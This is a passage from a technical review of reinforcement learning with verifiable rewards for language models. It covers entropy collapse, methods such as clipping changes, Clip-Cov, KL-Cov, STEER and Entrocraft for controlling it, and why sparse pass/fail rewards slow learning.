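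Chen and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that RLVR teaches nothing new. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts, even though the total fell because it lost a larger number of others. Some of this turnover may be chance, since a problem with a 0.1% success rate produces no success in 256 attempts 77% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

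Two other papers make a similar distinction between easy and hard problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that concentrating probability helps on easy problems, but that entropy needs to be preserved on problems at the edge of the model's ability. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

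### Which entropy did the model lose?

Yu and colleagues tested whether methods that preserve more entropy produce better models, as would be expected if low entropy were harmful in itself. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on the same 8,000 problems. The final ranking by accuracy did not match the ranking by entropy at either size. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies but the highest average accuracy on five benchmarks. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model reached 71.0% on MATH-500, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

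Part of the explanation is that wrong responses have higher token entropy than correct ones. Yu and colleagues compared the two on the same questions and found this difference in all 12 models they examined, and it was clear in 10. A model's entropy will therefore fall if the model merely replaces wrong responses with correct ones.

To find out whether useful variety had also been lost, Yu and colleagues grouped correct responses with valid reasoning by their main solution strategy, or *mode*. The effective number of modes is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the strategies' shares. Two equally common strategies count as 2 modes, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as 1.38, so going from the first to the second would retain 69% of the modes. The researchers call a loss of modes *harmful collapse* only if it coincides with lower pass@k at large k or worse results on unfamiliar kinds of problems.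 Removing errors or settling on one wording of each strategy does not meet this definition.

| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 pass@64 | Modes retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

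By this standard, GTPO's near-zero entropy did harm the model in a way that accuracy did not measure. GTPO retained the fewest modes and had the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes. EP-GRPO, which adjusts advantages according to entropy, retained the most modes with no loss in pass@64. Methods that kept more modes generally had higher pass@64, but the comparison covers only one model family and five or six methods per model size, each run once.

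The seventh model in the 7-billion-parameter group, trained with Clip-Cov, lost nearly all its MATH-500 accuracy between steps 3,600 and 4,000, falling from 60.8% to 0.2%, and never recovered. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for step 3,600.) Responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share containing an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues suspect a vicious circle in which nearly every rollout fails, so all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero, and training has almost no signal to correct the model. An entropy curve alone would not diagnose this kind of failure, and they recommend also tracking response length and reward variance.

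Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, estimated how much of the lost variety was errors. They measured how far 16 final answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, using Olmo 3 models that had gone through several kinds of post-training, and repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers. The share was 57 to 64% in mathematics, 38% on the programming benchmark MBPP and under 10% on another, HumanEval. The lost variety was therefore partly errors and partly differences among correct answers, in proportions that depended on the task.

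### Varied reasoning that ignores the question

Stable entropy can also be misleading. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied models that act over several turns, for example by pushing boxes in the puzzle Sokoban. They found that a model's reasoning could stay varied while it stopped depending on the situation in front of it, a failure they call *template collapse*. They describe it with an identity from information theory. With X as the input and Z as the reasoning,

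H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Entropy curves track H(Z | X), the variety of the reasoning Z for a given input X. The *mutual information*, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning tells us about which input produced it. Suppose a model has two equally common inputs and two equally likely lines of reasoning for each, all four different. H(Z | X) is 0.69 nats, H(Z) is 1.39 and the mutual information is 0.69. If the model later uses the same two equally likely lines of reasoning for both inputs, H(Z | X) is still 0.69, but the mutual information is zero.

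Mutual information is impractical to calculate exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. They take a piece of reasoning, compute its probability under every prompt in the batch, and check whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest value. With 64 prompts, reasoning that does not depend on its prompt passes 1.56% of the time, the same as chance.

Wang, Gui and colleagues report in *RAGEN-v2*, an earlier version of the paper, that matching accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, a measure based on mutual information had a modest rank correlation with task success (+0.39), but in the expected direction. The correlations for entropy measures were negative, from −0.11 to −0.14.

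They trace template collapse to prompts whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. This makes the advantages small, so the update comes mainly from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which act the same way on every input. Changing the strength of those two terms shifted entropy but barely changed mutual information. Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards worked better. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it raised the peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. With Dr. GRPO, the average rose by only 0.8 points.

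### Variety in open-ended writing

A story has no single correct ending, so variety in fiction is useful for more than solving hard problems. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of human stories to four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), direct preference optimization (DPO, training on pairs of answers with one marked as better), and RLVR. They measured how unevenly each continuation moved between topics, since human authors linger on one subject and then jump to another. For stories from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness was 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below after supervised fine-tuning and about 22% below by the end of training. Conflict and surprise also declined, and neutral sentences became more common. Differences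 in style between continuations of *New Yorker* stories, workshop stories and amateur stories from a public website were more than 90% smaller than those between the human originals.

Preference training is only one cause of lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. In the version trained to reason at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning and DPO removed another 4%. In the version trained to answer directly, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23%. The final RLVR stage changed variety by 5% or less in either version, and models that went straight from pre-training to RLVR kept 93% of their variety on average.

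In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both fully trained versions. Yet a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only with RLVR kept almost all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. The judge compares individual stories, so its scores don't penalize a model for writing much the same story 16 times.

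## Can entropy be controlled while the reward stays a single number?

Developers can keep entropy from collapsing without adding information to the reward. Some methods reward entropy directly, and others change how much particular tokens or rollouts count in the update. These controls often raise pass@k as well as entropy, but their effect on average accuracy varies widely between studies.

### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

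The traditional method adds an entropy bonus to the quantity that training maximizes:

average reward + α · H

A larger α makes the bonus stronger. The bonus changes each token's logit in proportion to −π(a) · (log π(a) + H), the rate derived earlier, so it raises the logits of tokens with probability below e^(−H) and lowers those above it. It does this whether or not a token helps answer the question.

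With a large vocabulary, much of the entropy added by an entropy bonus can be noise. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99%. If the remaining 1% goes to a single sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.056 nats. If that 1% is spread evenly over 150,000 other tokens, most of them nonsense in that context, the entropy is 0.175 nats, so the bonus is about three times as large. At that rate, a 400-token response has a 98% chance of containing at least one of those other tokens.

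The right value of α is also hard to find. When Cui and colleagues tried values of 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus had little influence on entropy, while at 0.01 entropy exploded. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than with other methods.

Skywork-OR1 proposed adjusting α during training. The bonus applies only while entropy is below a chosen threshold, and α grows a little at each step below the threshold and shrinks at each step above it. This bonus improved AIME 2024 accuracy in the experiment by Jin and colleagues described earlier, but its benefit was less clear on other tests. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4% with a threshold of 0.37 and 43.1% with a threshold of 0.2, compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO. On programming and instruction-following, accuracy fell from 21.1% with plain GRPO to 18.0% and 19.2% with the same two thresholds.

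Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy. The penalty discourages any large change in the model's probabilities, including changes that turn wrong answers into right ones. *DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, left the penalty out on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. *ProRL*, however, kept a KL penalty to stabilize entropy.

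### The two clipping bounds

DAPO controls entropy by changing the clipping rule. The usual rule stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its value at the time of sampling. This upper bound is 0.012 for a token sampled at a probability of 0.01, but 1.08 for a token sampled at 0.9, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore mainly restrains unlikely tokens, whose rise would increase entropy. In DAPO's training runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2.

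Their remedy, *clip-higher*, raises the upper bound to 1.28, so the unlikely token can reach 0.0128 before training stops raising its probability in that batch. Climbing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 16 batches in steps of 28%, compared with 22 in steps of 20%. The researchers left the lower bound at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push unlikely tokens towards zero.

Clip-higher raised entropy on Qwen2.5-32B, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38%, a small part of DAPO's total improvement from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% with all its changes. Clip-higher needs several updates per batch to have much effect (DAPO used 16). Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *STARE* that it is largely inactive when the model stays close to the version that wrote the rollouts, because the ratio ρ then stays near one.

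*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two clipping bounds have opposite effects. At most positions, a trained language model strongly favours one token. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. The tokens that move past a clipping bound are therefore usually unlikely. The upper clip stops their probabilities from rising further, which lowers entropy compared with an unclipped update, while the lower clip stops them from falling further, which keeps entropy higher.

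To separate the effect of clipping from that of the reward, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards. These have no effect on entropy on average, so any steady trend must come from clipping. With the standard bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, entropy fell because the upper clip had the stronger effect. Loosening the upper bound raised entropy, while loosening the lower bound reduced it. In a newly initialized network, which has no favoured tokens, entropy stayed roughly constant, as their theory predicts.

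Random rewards lowered entropy in Llama and Olmo models too. Park and colleagues suggest that this drop in entropy is the main effect of random rewards and may explain the benchmark gains described earlier. But those gains appeared mostly in Qwen models, so lower entropy cannot fully explain them.

Their proofs assume simple gradient steps, while real training uses AdamW. To test whether this matters, they copied a Qwen2.5-3B run after its first AdamW update, then gave each copy the same second update with different clipping. The lower clip raised entropy by about 0.0005 nats, and the upper clip lowered it by about 0.0015 nats.

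With real rewards, entropy fell even without the upper clip, because the reward itself also lowers entropy. Removing the upper clip still helped the model solve more problems over many attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks was 58.5% without the upper clip and 53.5% with both clips, while average accuracy hardly changed (38.2% and 38.0%). Removing only the lower clip reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and accuracy to 35.6%. The size of these drops is uncertain because each setting had only three runs, with standard deviations of about 1 to 5 points.

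### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues argue that clip-higher controls entropy too loosely. It brings more low-probability tokens into the update but does nothing about the small group of tokens that lower entropy most. They identify these tokens with the measure described earlier, which is a token's log-probability minus the average log-probability, multiplied by its advantage minus the average advantage.

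Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens for which this product lies between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and removes them from the update. KL-Cov instead takes the tokens with the highest products (the top 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one) and penalizes changes in their probabilities since sampling. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this slows the change without tying the model to its starting point.

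Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-32B, the average score was 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with clip-higher, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores ranged only from 38.6 to 40.6. The researchers suggest that the larger model gained more because pre-training had given it more potential to explore.

A weak baseline may also have contributed. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.8% on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO, barely more than the 7-billion-parameter model's 21.2%. The DAPO researchers reached 30% with plain GRPO on the same 32-billion-parameter model, although they allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens instead of 8,192.

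Other teams have found smaller gains or none. The table adds results from Jin and colleagues; Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*; and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*. The benchmarks and settings differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and model | GRPO | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
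| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.7 | 45.7 | 44.4 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 42.9 | – | 41.2 | – |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2 | 47.4 | 48.2 | – |

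Each of these teams was also proposing its own method, and may have tuned it more carefully than the competing methods. None of the others in the table tested a 32-billion-parameter model, so none reproduced the large gain at that size.

The benefit for pass@k is also uncertain. Jin and colleagues found that Clip-Cov raised pass@64 in mathematics from 71.3% to 75.8%, the best result of any method they tried, but Li and colleagues found that it lowered pass@32 from 74.0% to 71.7%.

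Jin and colleagues also tested whether it matters which tokens a method removes by dropping a small share of positive-advantage tokens at random. Random removal gave nearly the same average accuracy as Clip-Cov (44.9% versus 45.0%), but pass@64 was lower, at 73.1%, and entropy ended at 0.06 instead of 0.21. Choosing tokens by covariance thus preserved more variety.

Clip-Cov has had some success outside mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training AI agents, describes a run in which Clip-Cov worked after several other attempts had failed. Entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, and accuracy on the simpler questions improved.

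### Reweighting tokens

Clip-Cov uses a token's probability and advantage. Hao and colleagues show that the change in entropy also depends on whether clipping blocks the update and on how uncertain the model already was at that position. They combine all four factors into Ω, an estimate of how much the next update will change entropy at that position. In tests on three models, the rank correlation between Ω and the actual change was between 0.61 and 0.72, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for a covariance-based estimate.

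Their method, STEER, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a weight:

λ = exp(−c · |Ω| / largest |Ω| in the batch)

STEER sets the constant c so that the smallest possible weight is 0.7. A token with half the largest estimated entropy change gets a weight of √0.7, or about 0.84, and a token with almost no effect gets a weight close to 1. Because the formula uses the absolute value of Ω, STEER dampens sudden rises in entropy as well as sudden falls.

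On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STEER averaged 48.6 over six mathematics benchmarks, 4.4 points more than GRPO. On programming tasks, it beat GRPO by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Hao and colleagues also tried training with almost no clipping, letting ρ range from 0.01 to 6. In this setting, an entropy bonus drove entropy up rapidly and Clip-Cov could not control it reliably, while STEER kept it steady after an initial decline. GRPO's entropy collapsed, but it still scored 44.9, slightly more than with normal clipping.

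Other reweighting methods aim for a particular entropy. Jin and colleagues lower the weight of positive-advantage tokens when entropy is below a target and increase it again when entropy is above. With a target of 0.2, entropy ended at 0.19 and average math accuracy was 45.7%, only 0.7 points above GRPO. STARE also has a target and acts only when entropy is below it. It gives extra weight to the least likely tokens in successful rollouts, and one version reduces the weight of the least likely tokens in failed ones. Luo and colleagues report that STARE scored 4 to 8 points higher than DAPO on AIME 2024 and 2025.

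Luo and colleagues also propose an explanation for why entropy is sensitive to small interventions. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that in long responses the updates that raise entropy almost cancel those that lower it. Slightly changing the weight of a few tokens can then reverse the overall trend. This would explain how Clip-Cov can change the whole entropy curve by removing one token in 5,000, and why a poorly chosen setting can make entropy explode. They address the tuning problem by switching the intervention off as soon as entropy has recovered.

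### Following a chosen entropy curve

These methods leave open how much entropy a model should have. Cui and colleagues say they do not know whether an optimal level exists. Higher entropy is not always better, since it can also rise when outputs get worse. DAPO reports a case in which the training objective gave too little weight to each token of a very long response. The model was not penalized enough for gibberish and repetition, and both entropy and response length grew.

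The best level of entropy may also depend on the task and on how many attempts the model gets. Jin and colleagues, who trained only on mathematics, found that higher entropy correlated with higher pass@64 on all five mathematics benchmarks (0.13 to 0.59), but with lower average accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench (−0.89).

Li and colleagues built Entrocraft, a method that lets developers choose an entropy curve in advance, much as they choose a learning-rate schedule. It controls entropy by discarding whole rollouts. When entropy is below the target range, Entrocraft keeps a rollout of advantage A with probability exp(−10·A), or always if this exceeds 1. In the earlier example with two correct rollouts out of eight, the correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and are almost always discarded, while the six wrong ones are always kept. The update then only makes failed attempts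 less likely, which tends to raise entropy. When entropy is above the target range, the exponent becomes +10·A, so the method keeps the correct rollouts and discards nearly all the wrong ones.

On a hard problem where only one of eight rollouts is correct, the method almost certainly discards that rollout if entropy is too low.

A constant entropy target worked until about 200,000 training samples, when entropy began to fluctuate sharply and accuracy dropped. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model getting more answers right, which leaves fewer wrong rollouts, so each step that raises entropy depends on a handful of examples. Targets that were too high also made training unstable. The best schedule they tested lowered the target linearly, for example from 0.6 to 0.2.

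On Qwen3-4B-Base, Entrocraft raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 53.5%, and pass@32 from 74.0% to 78.2%. In longer training, between 100,000 and 400,000 samples, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 75.2% to 76.6% with GRPO and from 76.9% to 79.9% with Entrocraft. Clip-Cov reached 79.7% at 300,000 samples, then fell to 77.5% as its entropy rose sharply.

The gain over GRPO shrank as models got larger, from 6.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 1.9 at 8 billion and 1.2 at 14 billion. Cui and colleagues found that the gains from their methods grew with model size, so it is unclear whether entropy control matters more or less for larger models.

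### When every attempt fails

None of these methods can create a reward. If all eight rollouts for a problem fail, every advantage is zero. Clip-higher then has no upward update to enlarge, STEER and STARE multiply zero by a weight, and Entrocraft keeps eight rollouts that contribute nothing. Yu and colleagues found the same problem in the Clip-Cov run that broke down, where most updates around the time of the failure had neither differences in reward nor any tokens for Clip-Cov to remove. DAPO discards groups with no differences in reward and samples other problems. This keeps training going, but the model learns nothing about the problems it cannot solve.

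An entropy bonus still changes the model in this situation, but it cannot favour attempts that came closer to a solution. More varied sampling may produce a first success if the model already has a reasonable chance of one. On very hard problems, that chance can be too small for more variety to help. If a model solves a problem on 0.01% of attempts, about 0.08% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. Even if greater variety made success ten times as likely, more than 99% of groups would still earn no reward.

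## Why do rare rewards stall learning?

A reward that only marks a finished attempt as right or wrong slows learning for three reasons. Successes are rare on hard tasks, so most attempts get the same score. Each score carries very little information, however long the attempt was. The score also applies to the whole attempt, so it does not identify the step that caused the success or failure.

These difficulties can occur separately. A model that solves half its problems has plenty of successes to learn from, but it still gets only one pass-or-fail result for thousands of tokens. When a hard question has a one-word answer, it is clear which word mattered, but the model may almost never produce the right one.

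### The chance of a useful group

GRPO learns from a problem only if some rollouts in the group succeed and others fail. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G of them succeed with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate per rollout | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
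| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the chance of a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, peaks at a success rate of p = 0.5 and is close to G · p when p is small, where G is the group size. Doubling the group size on a very hard problem therefore roughly doubles the chance of a mixed group, but also doubles the compute. Very easy problems are just as uninformative, since only 7.7% of groups of eight are mixed at a success rate of 99%. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups of eight rollouts on a hard problem are uniform once the success rate drops below 8.3%. With 16 rollouts, the threshold is 4.2%.

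When every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Giving each failed answer a fixed penalty would not help much. The gradient of log π averages to zero over answers the model samples itself, because raising some probabilities must lower others. If nearly all answers fail, equal penalties therefore cancel out on average and mostly add noise.

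### One bit at most

A pass/fail result with success rate p carries on average

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 the average is 0.08 bits, and about four fifths of it comes from the rare successes: a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure 0.014. The essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer every time. At p = 0.01, that gives 6.6 bits per example instead of 0.08.

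These 0.08 bits are spread over a long rollout. At 18,000 tokens, the average length mentioned earlier for a small Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, that is less than five millionths of a bit per token. By comparison, pre-training offers up to 16 bits per token at the start and still a few bits once well underway, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

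An experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* fits this bound. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Training an add-on with only 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion. We would expect this if the rewards contain little information, but a small add-on would also be enough if the model already had most of the skill.

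Learning can be fast even when each attempt provides few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten update steps. It suggests this is because a pass/fail result is entirely about success at the task, whereas most of the information in ordinary text is about words that hardly matter to the task. This would also explain why fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, which gives it a target for every token, works less well than reinforcement learning. But even on this account, the model must already succeed at a reasonable rate, and developers often train it on examples of similar tasks first to get it there. More attempts can therefore make up for the low information in each one, as long as some of them succeed.

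### Credit for the right step

Suppose success depends mainly on an early choice between two methods, one that succeeds 75% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. If a group of eight rollouts splits evenly between them, the four that use the better method have an expected average advantage of +0.25 (without dividing by the standard deviation). If the group also splits evenly on a choice that makes no difference, such as writing "so" or "hence", the expected average advantage for either word is zero, but in any one group it is typically about 0.18 above or below zero.

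A long rollout contains thousands of irrelevant choices, and in a single group some of them will seem to matter more than the choice of method. Averaging over 100 groups reduces the typical error to 0.018, so training does credit the right choice if there are enough mixed groups.

Longer tasks make success rarer and credit harder to assign. If a task needs ten correct steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task on average once in 1,024 attempts. GRPO gives an attempt that fails at the tenth step the same reward as one that fails at the first. Scoring individual steps is one way to distinguish these attempts.

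### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* discards uniform groups using a procedure called *dynamic sampling*. It generates 16 rollouts per problem and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Otherwise, uniform groups would take up places in the batch and make the update smaller and noisier.

Dynamic sampling, the last change the researchers added to their recipe, brought the largest single gain, from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024. They report that total training time hardly changed because the model needed fewer update steps.

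Their main concern was problems that the model already solves every time, which become more common as training proceeds. Dropping those loses little, but the same rule also drops problems the model cannot yet solve, which it may learn the most from. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain both successes and failures. The system therefore has to generate about 1,000 rollouts to get one usable group, which will usually contain a single success.

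Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a second drawback of dynamic sampling in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They calculate that when a model has a 10% success rate on a problem and samples answers in groups of eight, dynamic sampling multiplies the average penalty for a wrong answer by 1.92 but barely changes the average credit for a right one. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled instead of building on the rare right ones.

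This conclusion does not follow from the calculation. The average penalty rises because the filter removes failed groups whose penalty was zero. The advantages in the remaining groups are unchanged and still sum to zero. Dynamic sampling strengthens the signal from easy and hard problems alike by filling the batch with mixed groups, but it does not shift the updates on hard problems towards penalties.

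Gan and colleagues' remedy still works well. They double the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half the answers are correct. On Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by about five points over the best competing method, and average pass@k by almost six. This suggests that rare successes should get more weight than GRPO gives them.

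### Do all-failed problems hold a model back?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found that models tended to perform worse when every rollout failed on a larger share of problems (correlation −0.86). They trained models with a weaker and a stronger version of GRPO. At a series of checkpoints, they recorded the share of problems on which every rollout failed and each version's test score relative to the better of the two.

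A correlation like this would appear even if problems where every attempt fails did no harm, because a better model has fewer of them. Whatever made one version of GRPO stronger could have improved both measures independently. Successive checkpoints of the same run also resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent data points would.

A better test is to directly reduce the share of problems where every rollout fails, and Zhang and colleagues' own method, AERO, comes close to such a test. AERO has a budget of 16 rollouts per problem and starts with 8. If none succeeds, it samples two more at a time until one does or the budget runs out. It also discards many of the wrong answers to hard problems before updating the model.

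| Model and task | All-failed problems, GRPO | All-failed problems, AERO | Test score, GRPO | Test score, AERO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 33.6% | 26.1% | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 24.4% | 17.8% | 46.9% | 48.0% |

The smaller model's gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and the larger model's is borderline (p = 0.05). AERO improved the score more clearly on programming tasks, from 23.8% to 26.4%. Its main benefit was cutting total computation roughly in half. All-failed groups waste computing power, but they probably explain much less of the difference in accuracy than a correlation of −0.86 suggests.

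### How lost variety makes rewards rarer

Entropy collapse and sparse rewards can make each other worse. *What Broke & Why* describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful attempts makes the model explore less, so it finds fewer new successes, and later updates reinforce an even narrower set of answers.

Suppose a model can solve a hard problem only by an unusual method, which it tries on 10% of attempts and which works 10% of the time. The success rate is then 1%, and 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. If training on other problems makes the model try this method a tenth as often, the success rate falls to 0.1% and the share of such groups to 0.8%. The rewards that could have made the method more common again now come about a tenth as often.

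Training on one problem affects others because they share the same parameters. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, express this with a formula. After an update on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

η · A(x, y) · [∇θ log π(y | x) · ∇θ log π(y′ | x′)]

where η is the learning rate, A the advantage, and the bracket the dot product of two gradients. If reinforcing y and reinforcing y′ would move the parameters in opposing directions, the dot product is negative, and rewarding y makes y′ less likely. A problem whose rollouts all fail can therefore get harder for the model, and it has no rewards of its own to reverse the trend.

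Nguyen and colleagues found that the probability of correct solutions the base model had written fell during training. Pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps, while average accuracy kept improving. *POPE* (2026) describes a similar effect when a model trains on an easy problem together with an unrelated hard one. The model soon earned rewards on the easy problem, while progress on the hard one stalled. According to *POPE*, rewarding pass@k directly is not a good solution because it shifts credit towards wrong answers to encourage variety, which weakens the signal from the few right ones.

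Aphale and Liu fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on example solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the data, then trained each version with GRPO, sampling eight answers per problem. Before reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning raised pass@1 from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. During reinforcement learning, however, the least fine-tuned version reached a peak pass@10 of 80.6%, compared with 48.1% for the most fine-tuned version.

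In one run of the most fine-tuned version, pass@1 dropped from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At a 2% success rate, the formula predicts that 85% of groups give no gradient. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with a pass@1 of 35 to 41%, did not collapse in this way after the same treatment.

This is good evidence that low entropy and failing rewards can occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. A group without a gradient can explain why a run fails to recover, but not why its accuracy fell. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay (a routine shrinking of the parameters) caused the fall, but they did not test this. When they raised the entropy of the most fine-tuned version by spreading some probability evenly over the vocabulary, its pass@1 rose to 60%, far above the 8.3% threshold, yet its peak pass@10 during reinforcement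 learning was only 21.4%. With pass@1 that high, rare rewards cannot have started the decline. The gap in pass@10 between the least and most fine-tuned versions was also much smaller in a more thorough evaluation with 128 samples per problem, at 59.7% versus 55.3%.

### Agents that act over many turns

Both problems are severe for models that act in an environment, because one task can take dozens of turns with a single reward at the end. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied two text-based benchmarks, ScienceWorld (science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores), with tasks of more than 30 turns. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

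The method adds an entropy bonus averaged over all turns, plus a penalty whenever a token's entropy leaves a band around the average entropy across all earlier training steps. The penalty has the most weight at the start of training. The table gives the trained models' average success rates on familiar kinds of tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter model for ScienceWorld and a 3-billion-parameter one for ALFWorld.

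| Benchmark and algorithm | Without EPO | With EPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 38.4% | 96.8% |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 63.3% | 75.8% |

The very large gain on ScienceWorld is specific to PPO. GRPO reached 81.6% with the same sparse reward and without EPO, so sparse rewards alone cannot explain why PPO did so badly.

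The explanation in *EPO* also changed between versions. The original abstract describes a form of the feedback loop in which sparse feedback makes agents commit early to flawed, low-entropy strategies, and an ordinary entropy bonus later causes chaotic exploration. A February 2026 revision reports the same headline gains but attributes the failures to large swings in entropy, and explicitly not to entropy collapse.

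The training curves fit the revised explanation better. Under plain PPO, entropy fluctuated widely while rewards stagnated. With EPO, entropy declined smoothly from 1.2 to 0.3 as rewards rose, so the decline did no visible harm. The penalty for leaving the band was essential, since success on ScienceWorld levelled off at 50 to 60% with the entropy bonus alone.

Rewards can also collapse while entropy is rising. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports this pattern across several models and datasets. Suppressing the updates that raised entropy made training more stable. In runs prone to collapse, suppressing the updates that lowered entropy made the collapse happen sooner. An entropy bonus would probably make such runs worse.

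## Can hints, step scores or easier problems supply the missing signal?

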